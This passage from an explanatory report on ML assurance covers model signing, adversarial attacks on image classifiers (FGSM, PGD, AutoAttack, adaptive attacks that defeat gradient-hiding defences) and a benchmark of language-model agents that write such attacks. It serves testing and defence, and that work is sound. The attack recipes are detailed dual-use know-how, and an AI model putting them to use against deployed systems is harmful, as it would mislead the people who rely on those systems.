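6. The user's tool computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. It also compares the signer's identity with the one the user expects.

The user has to supply the expected identity in the last step. Whoever made the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own email address, and every mathematical check would have succeeded. Signing would have protected a user who required an identity belonging to OpenAI, if OpenAI had signed the real model. The user would also have needed to get that identity from OpenAI's own website, since the fake repository's description could have given the attacker's address as the right one.

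The attacker behind the Mir2k models could have signed both the clean template and the malicious one. A valid signature on an update shows that the same person made both versions, but this doesn't protect users if that person was dishonest from the start. The same is true of the timdedid models and the fake Llama model. A company that accepted only approved signers would have refused all of these models, but it would also have refused models from every honest hobbyist not on its list.

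Signing would not have stopped the July break-in either, because Hugging Face has to accept datasets from strangers. But it would have let users confirm afterwards that nobody had altered their copies of models, instead of relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

Adoption of signing is still limited. NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025, but Pillar Security found that templates and other accompanying files on Hugging Face mostly came with no guarantee of origin. Many GGUF models are conversions that volunteers make from a company's original release. Conversion changes the files, so the company's signature no longer matches, and the volunteer can sign only for their own version. To link it to the original, the volunteer would need to publish a record of the conversion that others could check, like the chain of records in Atlas.

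## Testing with projected gradient descent

A model file from the right publisher, with no malicious code, may still contain a model that misclassifies slightly altered images. To measure how often this happens, testers attack the model and report its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. A common attack for this purpose is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used both to test and to train image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

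### Robustness as a worst case

Ordinary training searches for the weights with the lowest average loss, or error. Mądry and colleagues add an attacker to this search:

minimum over θ of E[ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, x an input, y its correct label and L the loss. The attacker may add any change δ from the set S, which contains every change within the perturbation budget ε. E is the average over all inputs. The attacker picks the change that raises the loss most for each input, and the developer looks for the weights that keep the average of these losses lowest. A tester works with finished weights, so the tester only has to find the attacker's best change for each input.

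A value close to zero would be a very strong result, covering every attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But testers can't try every change, so they need a shortcut. A photograph of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel consists of 3,072 numbers, and moving each one up or down by the full budget already gives more than 10⁹²⁴ combinations.

### FGSM and PGD

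The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which the pedestrian team used, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the altered input as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss. FGSM uses only its sign, so every pixel moves by the full budget. Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes do so much damage. In a linear model like the bank's, the effects of changing each input add up, so thousands of invisible changes to a large image can move the score a long way.

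For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst possible change. In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, and a single long step can miss. PGD takes many short steps instead:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
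4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Start again from other random points, and keep any altered image that fools the model.

Testers restart PGD because the loss can have many separate peaks, and a single run climbs only one of them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found peaks that were far apart but very similar in height. They therefore conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than PGD. The conjecture is reasonable, though they acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out a few isolated higher peaks.

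### A worked example

In this example, a linear classifier has three input features with weights (2, −1, 0.5). It classifies an input correctly when a score called the margin is above zero, and the input under attack has a margin of 0.30. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.04. For simplicity, the attack starts from the input itself instead of a random point.

To lower the margin, the attacker decreases the first and third inputs and increases the second. Shifting each input by the same amount lowers the margin by 3.5 times that amount, since 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5.

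| Step | Shift before projection | Shift after projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05 |

The third step flips the label. A tester who stopped after two steps, or who took eight steps of 0.01, would have recorded this input as robust. FGSM would have reached −0.05 in one step, because the model is linear.

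### Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training runs the same attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. It then runs a new attack against the updated weights for the next batch.

Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that with larger budgets a network can overfit to the narrow range of images FGSM produces and then have no resistance to PGD. A gate that tests only with FGSM could pass such a model, so the second attack in the pedestrian policy is useful.

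Training against PGD works better but needs a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained the smallest networks they tried this way, the networks gave the same answer for every image. PGD training is also slow, because every step of the attack requires another pass through the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the usual ten-step attack, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation.

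Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network in the 2017 paper reached 95.2% accuracy with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Its error rate therefore rose from 4.8% to 12.7%, and users would notice the extra errors every day even if nobody attacked the network.

To check whether this loss is typical, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with normally trained models of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but the exact matches alone give a similar result for CIFAR-10 (7.92 points). Bunzel complains that papers on robust models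 rarely report this loss, so a company that reads "84% accuracy" can't tell whether it would lose two points or ten. A release gate should therefore set a minimum for clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) as well as for robust accuracy.

### Scores in 2017 and now

Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks with increasingly strong attacks. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

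| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| A short PGD attack | 93.2 (40 steps) | 50.0 (7 steps) |
| The strongest PGD attack | 89.3 (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8 (20 steps) |

The MNIST perturbation budget is nearly ten times as large because the digits are almost pure black and white and stay legible after big changes. For comparison, FGSM cut a normally trained MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

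RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is the usual source for current results. According to its founding paper, *RobustBench* (2020), it scores every model with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack and adds results from outside researchers who design attacks for a particular defence. The 2017 CIFAR-10 model now scores 44.04%, less than two points below the original figure, so it has held up well against years of newer attacks.

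In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard was by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy, but they measured these themselves and their model isn't on the leaderboard. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on the leaderboard is only 42.66%.

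Progress has required a lot of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their model on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 real photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. The model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images under attack. Its accuracy under attack is 78.7% of its clean accuracy, so it would narrowly fail the pedestrian team's 80% rule if that rule used AutoAttack.

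Bartoldson and colleagues don't expect size alone to fix this either. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results, which shows robust accuracy levelling off at about 90%. People seem to have a similar limit. In a small study, volunteers also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer matched their original labels. One photograph of a horse, for example, had stopped looking like a horse. To pass a gate that required 95% robust accuracy at this perturbation budget, a model would therefore have to give some answers that most people would call wrong. The researchers also estimate that even reaching human-level accuracy with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

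### Why passing a PGD test proves little

True robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no change within the budget makes the model answer wrongly. PGD tries only a tiny fraction of those changes. A successful attack proves a weakness, but a better attack might still succeed where PGD fails. Accuracy measured with PGD is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which can be much lower.

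The MNIST results above depend on the tester's effort. Robust accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when Mądry and colleagues attacked the same model with more steps and restarts. The step size may have contributed to the drop. Each step was 0.01, so a pixel could move by at most 0.4 in 40 steps, while the allowed range was 0.6 wide. A pixel that started near one end of that range couldn't reach the other end in 40 steps. Steps that are too large cause a different problem, because the attack jumps back and forth over the peak in the loss.

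A team that wants to pass its own gate can therefore weaken the attack, perhaps unintentionally. The pass condition should fix the budget, the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts. It should also count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 20 out of 100 and another fools images 11 to 30. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 80%, but a real attacker can choose between them for each image, so the correct figure is 70%.

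### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences make the gradient useless, often by accident. PGD then fails even though many adversarial examples exist, and running it for more steps doesn't help. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for this problem. All nine had just been accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, and none came with a proof of its claimed resistance to white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under each paper's own threat model.

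They found three ways of hiding a gradient, and the table gives an example of each.

| What hides the gradient | Example | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step with no usable slope | Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Randomness | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Very long chains of computation | PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

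Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real model forwards but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient. The approximation is slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps it leads to an adversarial example. The defended model's accuracy under attack was 30%, compared with 47% in the same study for the model by Mądry and colleagues, which had no encoding.

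Random resizing misleads an attacker who computes the gradient for a single random version of the image, but the attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many versions. The defence's designers had considered a stronger attack of that kind and dismissed it as computationally impossible. PixelDefend cleans up each image with a generative model before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes or explodes as it is propagated back through that computation. Athalye and colleagues got around this with another approximation.

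The defence by Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that didn't hide gradients, and the results of the new attacks were consistent with its claims.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradients:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
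- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successful attacks.

Some test results should be impossible if the attack works properly. A white-box attacker, for example, can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack should lower accuracy at least as much. But in the paper that introduced thermometer encoding, images borrowed from an attack on another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the direct white-box attack cut it only to 80%. Mądry and colleagues give another example. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a plain grey square, yet an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.7.

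These checks take little compute, and a gate could reject any PGD result that fails one of them. Athalye and colleagues warn that they don't catch everything. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated check that recognised 11 of 12 defences known to hide gradients, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be anywhere from 64% to nearly 100%.

The problem persists. With MeanSparse added, the leading model on RobustBench scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put the combination in first place. An attack using the approximation trick lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same model without MeanSparse.

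### Certified robustness by randomised smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no change to a given input, up to a certain size, will alter the model's answer. For a linear model the proof is simple, because the distance to the nearest point where the answer flips is the margin divided by the ℓ2 length of the weights. In the worked example that is 0.30 ÷ 2.29, or about 0.13. The change that PGD found has an ℓ2 length of 0.17, which is outside the certified distance, as any change that flips the answer must be.

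Exact proofs of this kind are not practical for large neural networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the difficulty by building a new classifier around the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, lets the network classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image moves this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was and the vote can shift only by a limited amount. If the leading class wins a share p of the votes, the answer can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

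R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, the radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so hidden gradients don't matter, and it holds against every attack within the radius.

It doesn't establish that the answer is right. Cohen and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and certified. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy, where PGD gives an upper bound. Their ImageNet results, in per cent, were:

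| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

These radii are small. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of 8 steps on the 0–255 scale to 1,000 pixels, but a typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values. RobustBench's ImageNet tests let the attacker change all of them by 4 steps, which is an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. None of the certificates in the table covers that attack, and none covers stickers or rotations.

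Computing the exact vote share would require infinitely many noisy copies of an image, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so the 500 images they used would take about 15 hours one after another. Newer hardware is faster, but processing 100,000 copies per image still takes a lot of computation.

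The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a team has to deploy that version instead of the original network. Cohen and colleagues show that routine predictions can use just 100 copies of each image and take 0.15 seconds. With that setting, the classifier returned no answer for 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close. An attacker could deliberately raise that share, and the team would need to decide how to handle a payment or a camera image that gets no answer.

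Other methods can certify against ℓ∞ changes. RobustBench lists a small network from 2020 with a proven accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.4 points apart. But the network misclassifies more than half of the unaltered photographs.

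## Re-testing published defences with AutoAttack

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and with PGD they also choose the settings that determine how hard the test is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package that removes these choices by running the same four attacks with the same settings on every model.

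Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. For the 49 models without a random component, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in 48 cases. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. In the remaining case, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original paper had used a version of PGD that needed much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

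Some researchers didn't reply to requests for their models or couldn't supply them, so the sample leaves out defences that outsiders couldn't check. Those defences may well have done worse.

### Why the original tests were too weak

According to Croce and Hein, even papers that tried to follow published testing guidelines could report robustness figures that were far too high. They attribute much of this to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error for classifiers. Most papers also relied on PGD or weaker attacks, so a defence that happened to resist this type of attack looked robust.

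The number of steps does not reliably indicate how hard a test was. With a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so a paper that reports 1,000 steps may have tested its model no harder than one that reports 50. The best step size also differs from model to model, so a gate that prescribes one step size for every model will test some harder than others.

### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

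Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of Auto-PGD, which follows the gradient as PGD does but adjusts its step size during the run. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range at once. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, that is 16/255. In a run of 100 steps, it reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a review if either of these conditions holds:

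- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The last review left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since then.

The step size halves from 16/255 to 8/255 if 16 of the first 22 steps raised the loss (73%), but stays at 16/255 if 17 did (77%). After each halving, the attack resumes from the best altered image it has found. This lets it explore the whole range with large steps early on, then refine the best result with smaller ones. Each move also keeps a quarter of the previous move, which prevents the attack from changing direction too abruptly.

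The only setting left in Auto-PGD is the total number of steps. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models, using the cross-entropy loss for all of them, and it beat all six on 32 models. But the average gain was small. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best version of PGD. Replacing the cross-entropy loss made a bigger difference, lowering the average to 48.53%.

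### A loss that survives rescaling

A classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. Cross-entropy first converts the logits z into probabilities p, then takes −log p for the correct class y. Its gradient with respect to the image x is

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ

where the sum covers the wrong classes. If the model is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so the whole gradient almost disappears.

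Suppose a model gives an image the logits (10, 7, 4, 1), and the first class is correct. The probability of that class is about 95%, which leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the model's decision on any image, so the model is no more robust than before. But the probability of the second class is now about 10⁻¹³⁰, which is too small for the number format that most models use, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient then becomes exactly zero, and PGD never moves from its starting point.

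Ordinary training can produce large logits without anyone intending to mislead. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered the accuracy of one re-tested model only from 81.30% to 79.67%, but the same attack with a different loss lowered it to 41.16%. PGD with cross-entropy also became much more effective when Croce and Hein divided this model's logits by a constant.

Their alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

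DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the logits in the example,

DLR = −(10 − 7) / (10 − 4) = −0.5

Multiplying the logits by 100 gives a loss of −300/600, which is still −0.5, and leaves the gradient with respect to the image unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right and is positive when it is wrong.

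AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one particular wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

For the second class in the example, this gives −3/7.5 = −0.4. The denominator has to change because the original one would equal the numerator when t is the third-placed class, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attacker did. AutoAttack runs the targeted version against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

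### FAB, Square and the worst-case count

The other two attacks work differently, so a defence that happens to block Auto-PGD still has to resist them. FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the input, and the tester then checks whether that change fits the budget. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards the nearest point on it. It needs gradients, but it seems to work better than PGD when a defence distorts them.

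Square uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square blocks of the image, checks the model's scores, and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to a mistake. AutoAttack limits Square to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three CIFAR-10 defences under each attack, at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

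| Defence | Claimed in its paper | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| A replacement for the cross-entropy training loss | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

A tester who used only cross-entropy would have confirmed the claim for bilateral adversarial training and thought the second defence almost unbreakable. FAB didn't fool k-winners-take-all on any image it had classified correctly, while Square, the only one of the four attacks that doesn't use gradients, did best against it. Combining the attacks also matters, because FAB alone left bilateral adversarial training with 29.10% accuracy, but about 2% of the test images resisted FAB and fell to another attack.

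Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks and was never more than 12 points worse than the best one on any model. FAB was up to 59 points worse than the best, Square up to 70 and cross-entropy up to 89.

AutoAttack's figures are only upper bounds on true robust accuracy. When Croce and Hein ran Square with twice as many queries and ten restarts, the accuracy of k-winners-take-all fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

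### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to defeat. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker should design the attack after the defence is final, and that anyone who later changes the defence needs a new attack. Otherwise the designers can adjust a defence until it beats one known attack, even though it may still fail against others.

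Almost no papers on defences included an adaptive attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did in 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked how good these tests were. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them, although almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

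K-winners-take-all was one of the thirteen defences. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are among the largest, so the model's output jumps. Between jumps the output is nearly flat, and the gradient there doesn't indicate what the output will be after the next jump. The designers intended this to defeat gradient-based attacks.

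Tramèr and colleagues first attacked k-winners-take-all with 400 steps of PGD instead of the original 40 and saw the loss fluctuate wildly, as if the attack were finding adversarial examples by luck. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%, compared with the 50.0% the original paper had claimed. They used a different network from the one in the AutoAttack test, so the 18.50% there isn't directly comparable. The defence had also been combined with adversarial training, which normally gives substantial robustness by itself, so adding k-winners-take-all had made the model less robust.

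Another of the thirteen defences tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the logits changed too much, on the theory that adversarial examples are less stable than real photographs. It detected a reported 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8/255. PGD tends to produce images about which the model is unusually confident, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce images very close to the boundary between classes, and the detector picks up both kinds as abnormal.

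Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked a real photograph from another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched those of the photograph. The model misclassified every altered image, and the detector caught 17% of them, or 10% in a more elaborate version with ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged over the noise during the attack, the detector caught none.

This result also weakens the opposite criticism, that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that even simple detectors recognise nearly all of AutoAttack's images at that budget, so an attack would rarely succeed in practice. The argument is fair for attackers who run AutoAttack unchanged, but an attacker who knows about the detector can search within the same budget for images that evade it, which AutoAttack never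 tries to do.

Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques, and their attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. But no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### Dummy classes

The more recent dummy-class defence shows how a model can do well on AutoAttack because of the attack's objective. A CIFAR-10 classifier normally has ten outputs, one for each class. The defence adds a dummy class for each, so "dog" is paired with "dummy dog". The model is trained to label ordinary photographs of dogs "dog" and adversarially altered ones "dummy dog". In use, the classifier converts "dummy dog" back to "dog", so either output counts as correct for a photograph of a dog.

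AutoAttack tries to push the score for "dog" below the highest other score. The easiest way is to raise the score for "dummy dog", because the model has learned to assign altered images to that class. Suppose the scores are 5 for "dog", 8 for "dummy dog" and 6 for "cat". AutoAttack counts this as a success because 5 is less than 8, but the classifier still outputs "dog". To cause a real mistake, the attacker has to raise the score for "cat" above both.

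Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed an attack that lowers both scores together. The weight on the true class is

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_d)))

where z_d is the logit of the paired dummy class and c sets how sharply the weight shifts. The dummy class gets the weight 1 − α. With c = 2 and the scores above, α is about 0.002, so the attack concentrates almost entirely on "dummy dog". If "dog" overtakes it again, the weight moves back.

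The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255 for dummy classes combined with three kinds of adversarial training. The last column gives accuracy under the stronger version of the attack, which takes 1,000 steps.

| Training method and dataset | AutoAttack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 58.61 | 29.52 |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 50.18 | 39.83 |
| Consistency training, CIFAR-10 | 57.18 | 31.32 |
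| PGD training, CIFAR-100 | 25.20 | 10.55 |

On the first of these models, a 100-step version of the tailored attack typically did more damage within three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. A buyer who relied on AutoAttack would have thought this model much more robust than the adversarially trained network of 2017, which scores 44.04%. Under the tailored attack it is considerably less robust than that network, though the comparison is rough because the two differ in design.

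Yu and colleagues point out that testers design their methods around existing defences, so a new type of defence can always arise that those methods don't anticipate. Fixed test sets have also proved inadequate for language-model defences. *Auto-ART* cites a defended model on which a new attack objective raised the attack success rate from 2% to 50%.

### Defences that use randomness or clean up the image

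Some defences add a random step, so the same image can get different answers. Where the randomness had much effect, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD and judged each change in Square by its average effect over 20 runs. FAB is poorly suited to such models because the images it produces lie on the boundary between classes, where a little randomness can return them to the correct class. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, and the robust accuracy of its adversarially trained version fell from a claimed 52.8% to 26.3%.

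Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues examined one randomised classifier that misclassified unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time by chance. An attacker could send it the same image until it made a mistake. With a 5% error rate and independent attempts, at least one of 60 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. A gate for such a model should therefore specify the number of attempts as well as the perturbation budget.

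Diffusion purification is a newer defence that adds noise to an image and has a generative model remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. As with PixelDefend, the gradient of this process is easy to get wrong. *Auto-ART* reports that earlier tests used flawed gradients and often purified each image only once. When researchers corrected both problems, the apparent robustness collapsed, even for versions that took a majority vote over several purified copies. A separate group reached the same conclusion.

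### Attacks outside the budget

Like the pedestrian team's FGSM test, AutoAttack allows only small changes to each pixel, so it doesn't cover stickers or rotations. Turning a photograph by a few degrees can change most of its pixels considerably, although a person sees the same object. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that robustness to one kind of attack doesn't transfer to others, so adversarial training against small pixel changes gives little assurance against stickers or rotations.

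*Auto-ART* describes a study that tested 16 models against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack for each model, accuracy was below that of random guessing. Average accuracy across attacks does not show this, because a model can do well against most attacks and still fail completely against one.

The RobustBench leaderboard has a separate ranking for common corruptions such as blur. But those corruptions are the same for every model, and an attacker who can choose the type and strength of blur for each image will probably cause more errors.

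### What a standard test is good for

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack, and it does this job well. For the defence that replaces the cross-entropy training loss, it reduced accuracy under attack from 31.4% to zero without anyone studying how the defence worked. A team considering a published defence can run AutoAttack first and save its experts' time for the defences that survive.

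A common test also makes results comparable. On the papers' own figures, bilateral adversarial training looked far better than the adversarially trained network of 2017, but under AutoAttack it scores 26.93% and the 2017 network scores 44.04%. Several other defences that claimed the best results of their time were also less robust than the 2017 network. Before a common test existed, researchers could easily have spent years building on the wrong ideas. *RobustBench* extended the comparison to more than 120 models, and accepts only certain kinds of model so that their results are roughly comparable.

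Teams may not need AutoAttack for many models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured the robustness of 326 image classifiers with FGSM and PGD, and report that a comparison with AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions. Many of these classifiers had no special defence, so there was little to make a simple attack overestimate their robustness.

This suggests that a gate should require a plain network, with or without adversarial training, to reach a minimum score under AutoAttack. If the developers have added a detector, a random step, a purifier, extra classes or anything else between the attacker and the model's output, people who didn't build the model should also test it with an adaptive attack. These testers should have the source code, since Tramèr and colleagues found several weaknesses by reading the code.

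### Can language-model agents write the attacks?

The second part of such a gate, an adaptive attack, takes an expert's time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do this work. An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that the defended model gets wrong. It can also read the paper that introduced the defence. The researchers counted a defence as broken if accuracy on the altered images fell below half the accuracy on the originals.

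The researchers began with 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 that described suitable, sufficiently different defences with public code. After a few hours of work on each, they could reproduce only 46. Most of the others needed outdated software or came without adequate instructions. A company that wants to re-test a published defence may therefore be unable to get it running.

The 46 papers yielded 51 working defences. The benchmark also includes 24 exercises from an online course, which rewrite known defences in code that is easy to analyse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, broke 18 of the 24 exercises. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 of them but did best on the research code, where it broke 11 of the 51 defences.

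The agents worked in four stages, which show where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the research code:

| Stage | Defences completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack (FGSM) work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack (PGD) work | 11 |

Many failures were ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Other failures came from hidden gradients. In one case the agent replaced a missing gradient with one that added up the pixels, which is a valid formula but useless for finding adversarial examples. When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, which is when adaptive attacks are needed most, the agent never worked out how to fix it.

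The scores date from early 2025 and probably understate what newer agents can do. Carlini and colleagues note that agents' scores on a software-repair test rose from 4% to 55% in under a year. The models could also have seen published attacks on some of the defences during training, though giving the agents those attack papers didn't help them much.

Each attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so a gate could include one for every release. If the agent breaks the defence, the team can check the altered images and stop the release without consulting an expert. If the agent fails, the team learns very little, because the agents in this test failed on 40 of the 51 research defences, including some that people had already broken.

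## Auditing hiring tools for bias in New York City

Overall accuracy is an average, so a model can score well and still treat one group of people much worse than another. A bias audit checks for this by comparing the model's results between groups. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial software. The requirement applies to tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote.

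### Which tools the law covers

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines this as a tool that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, specified in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) that a tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

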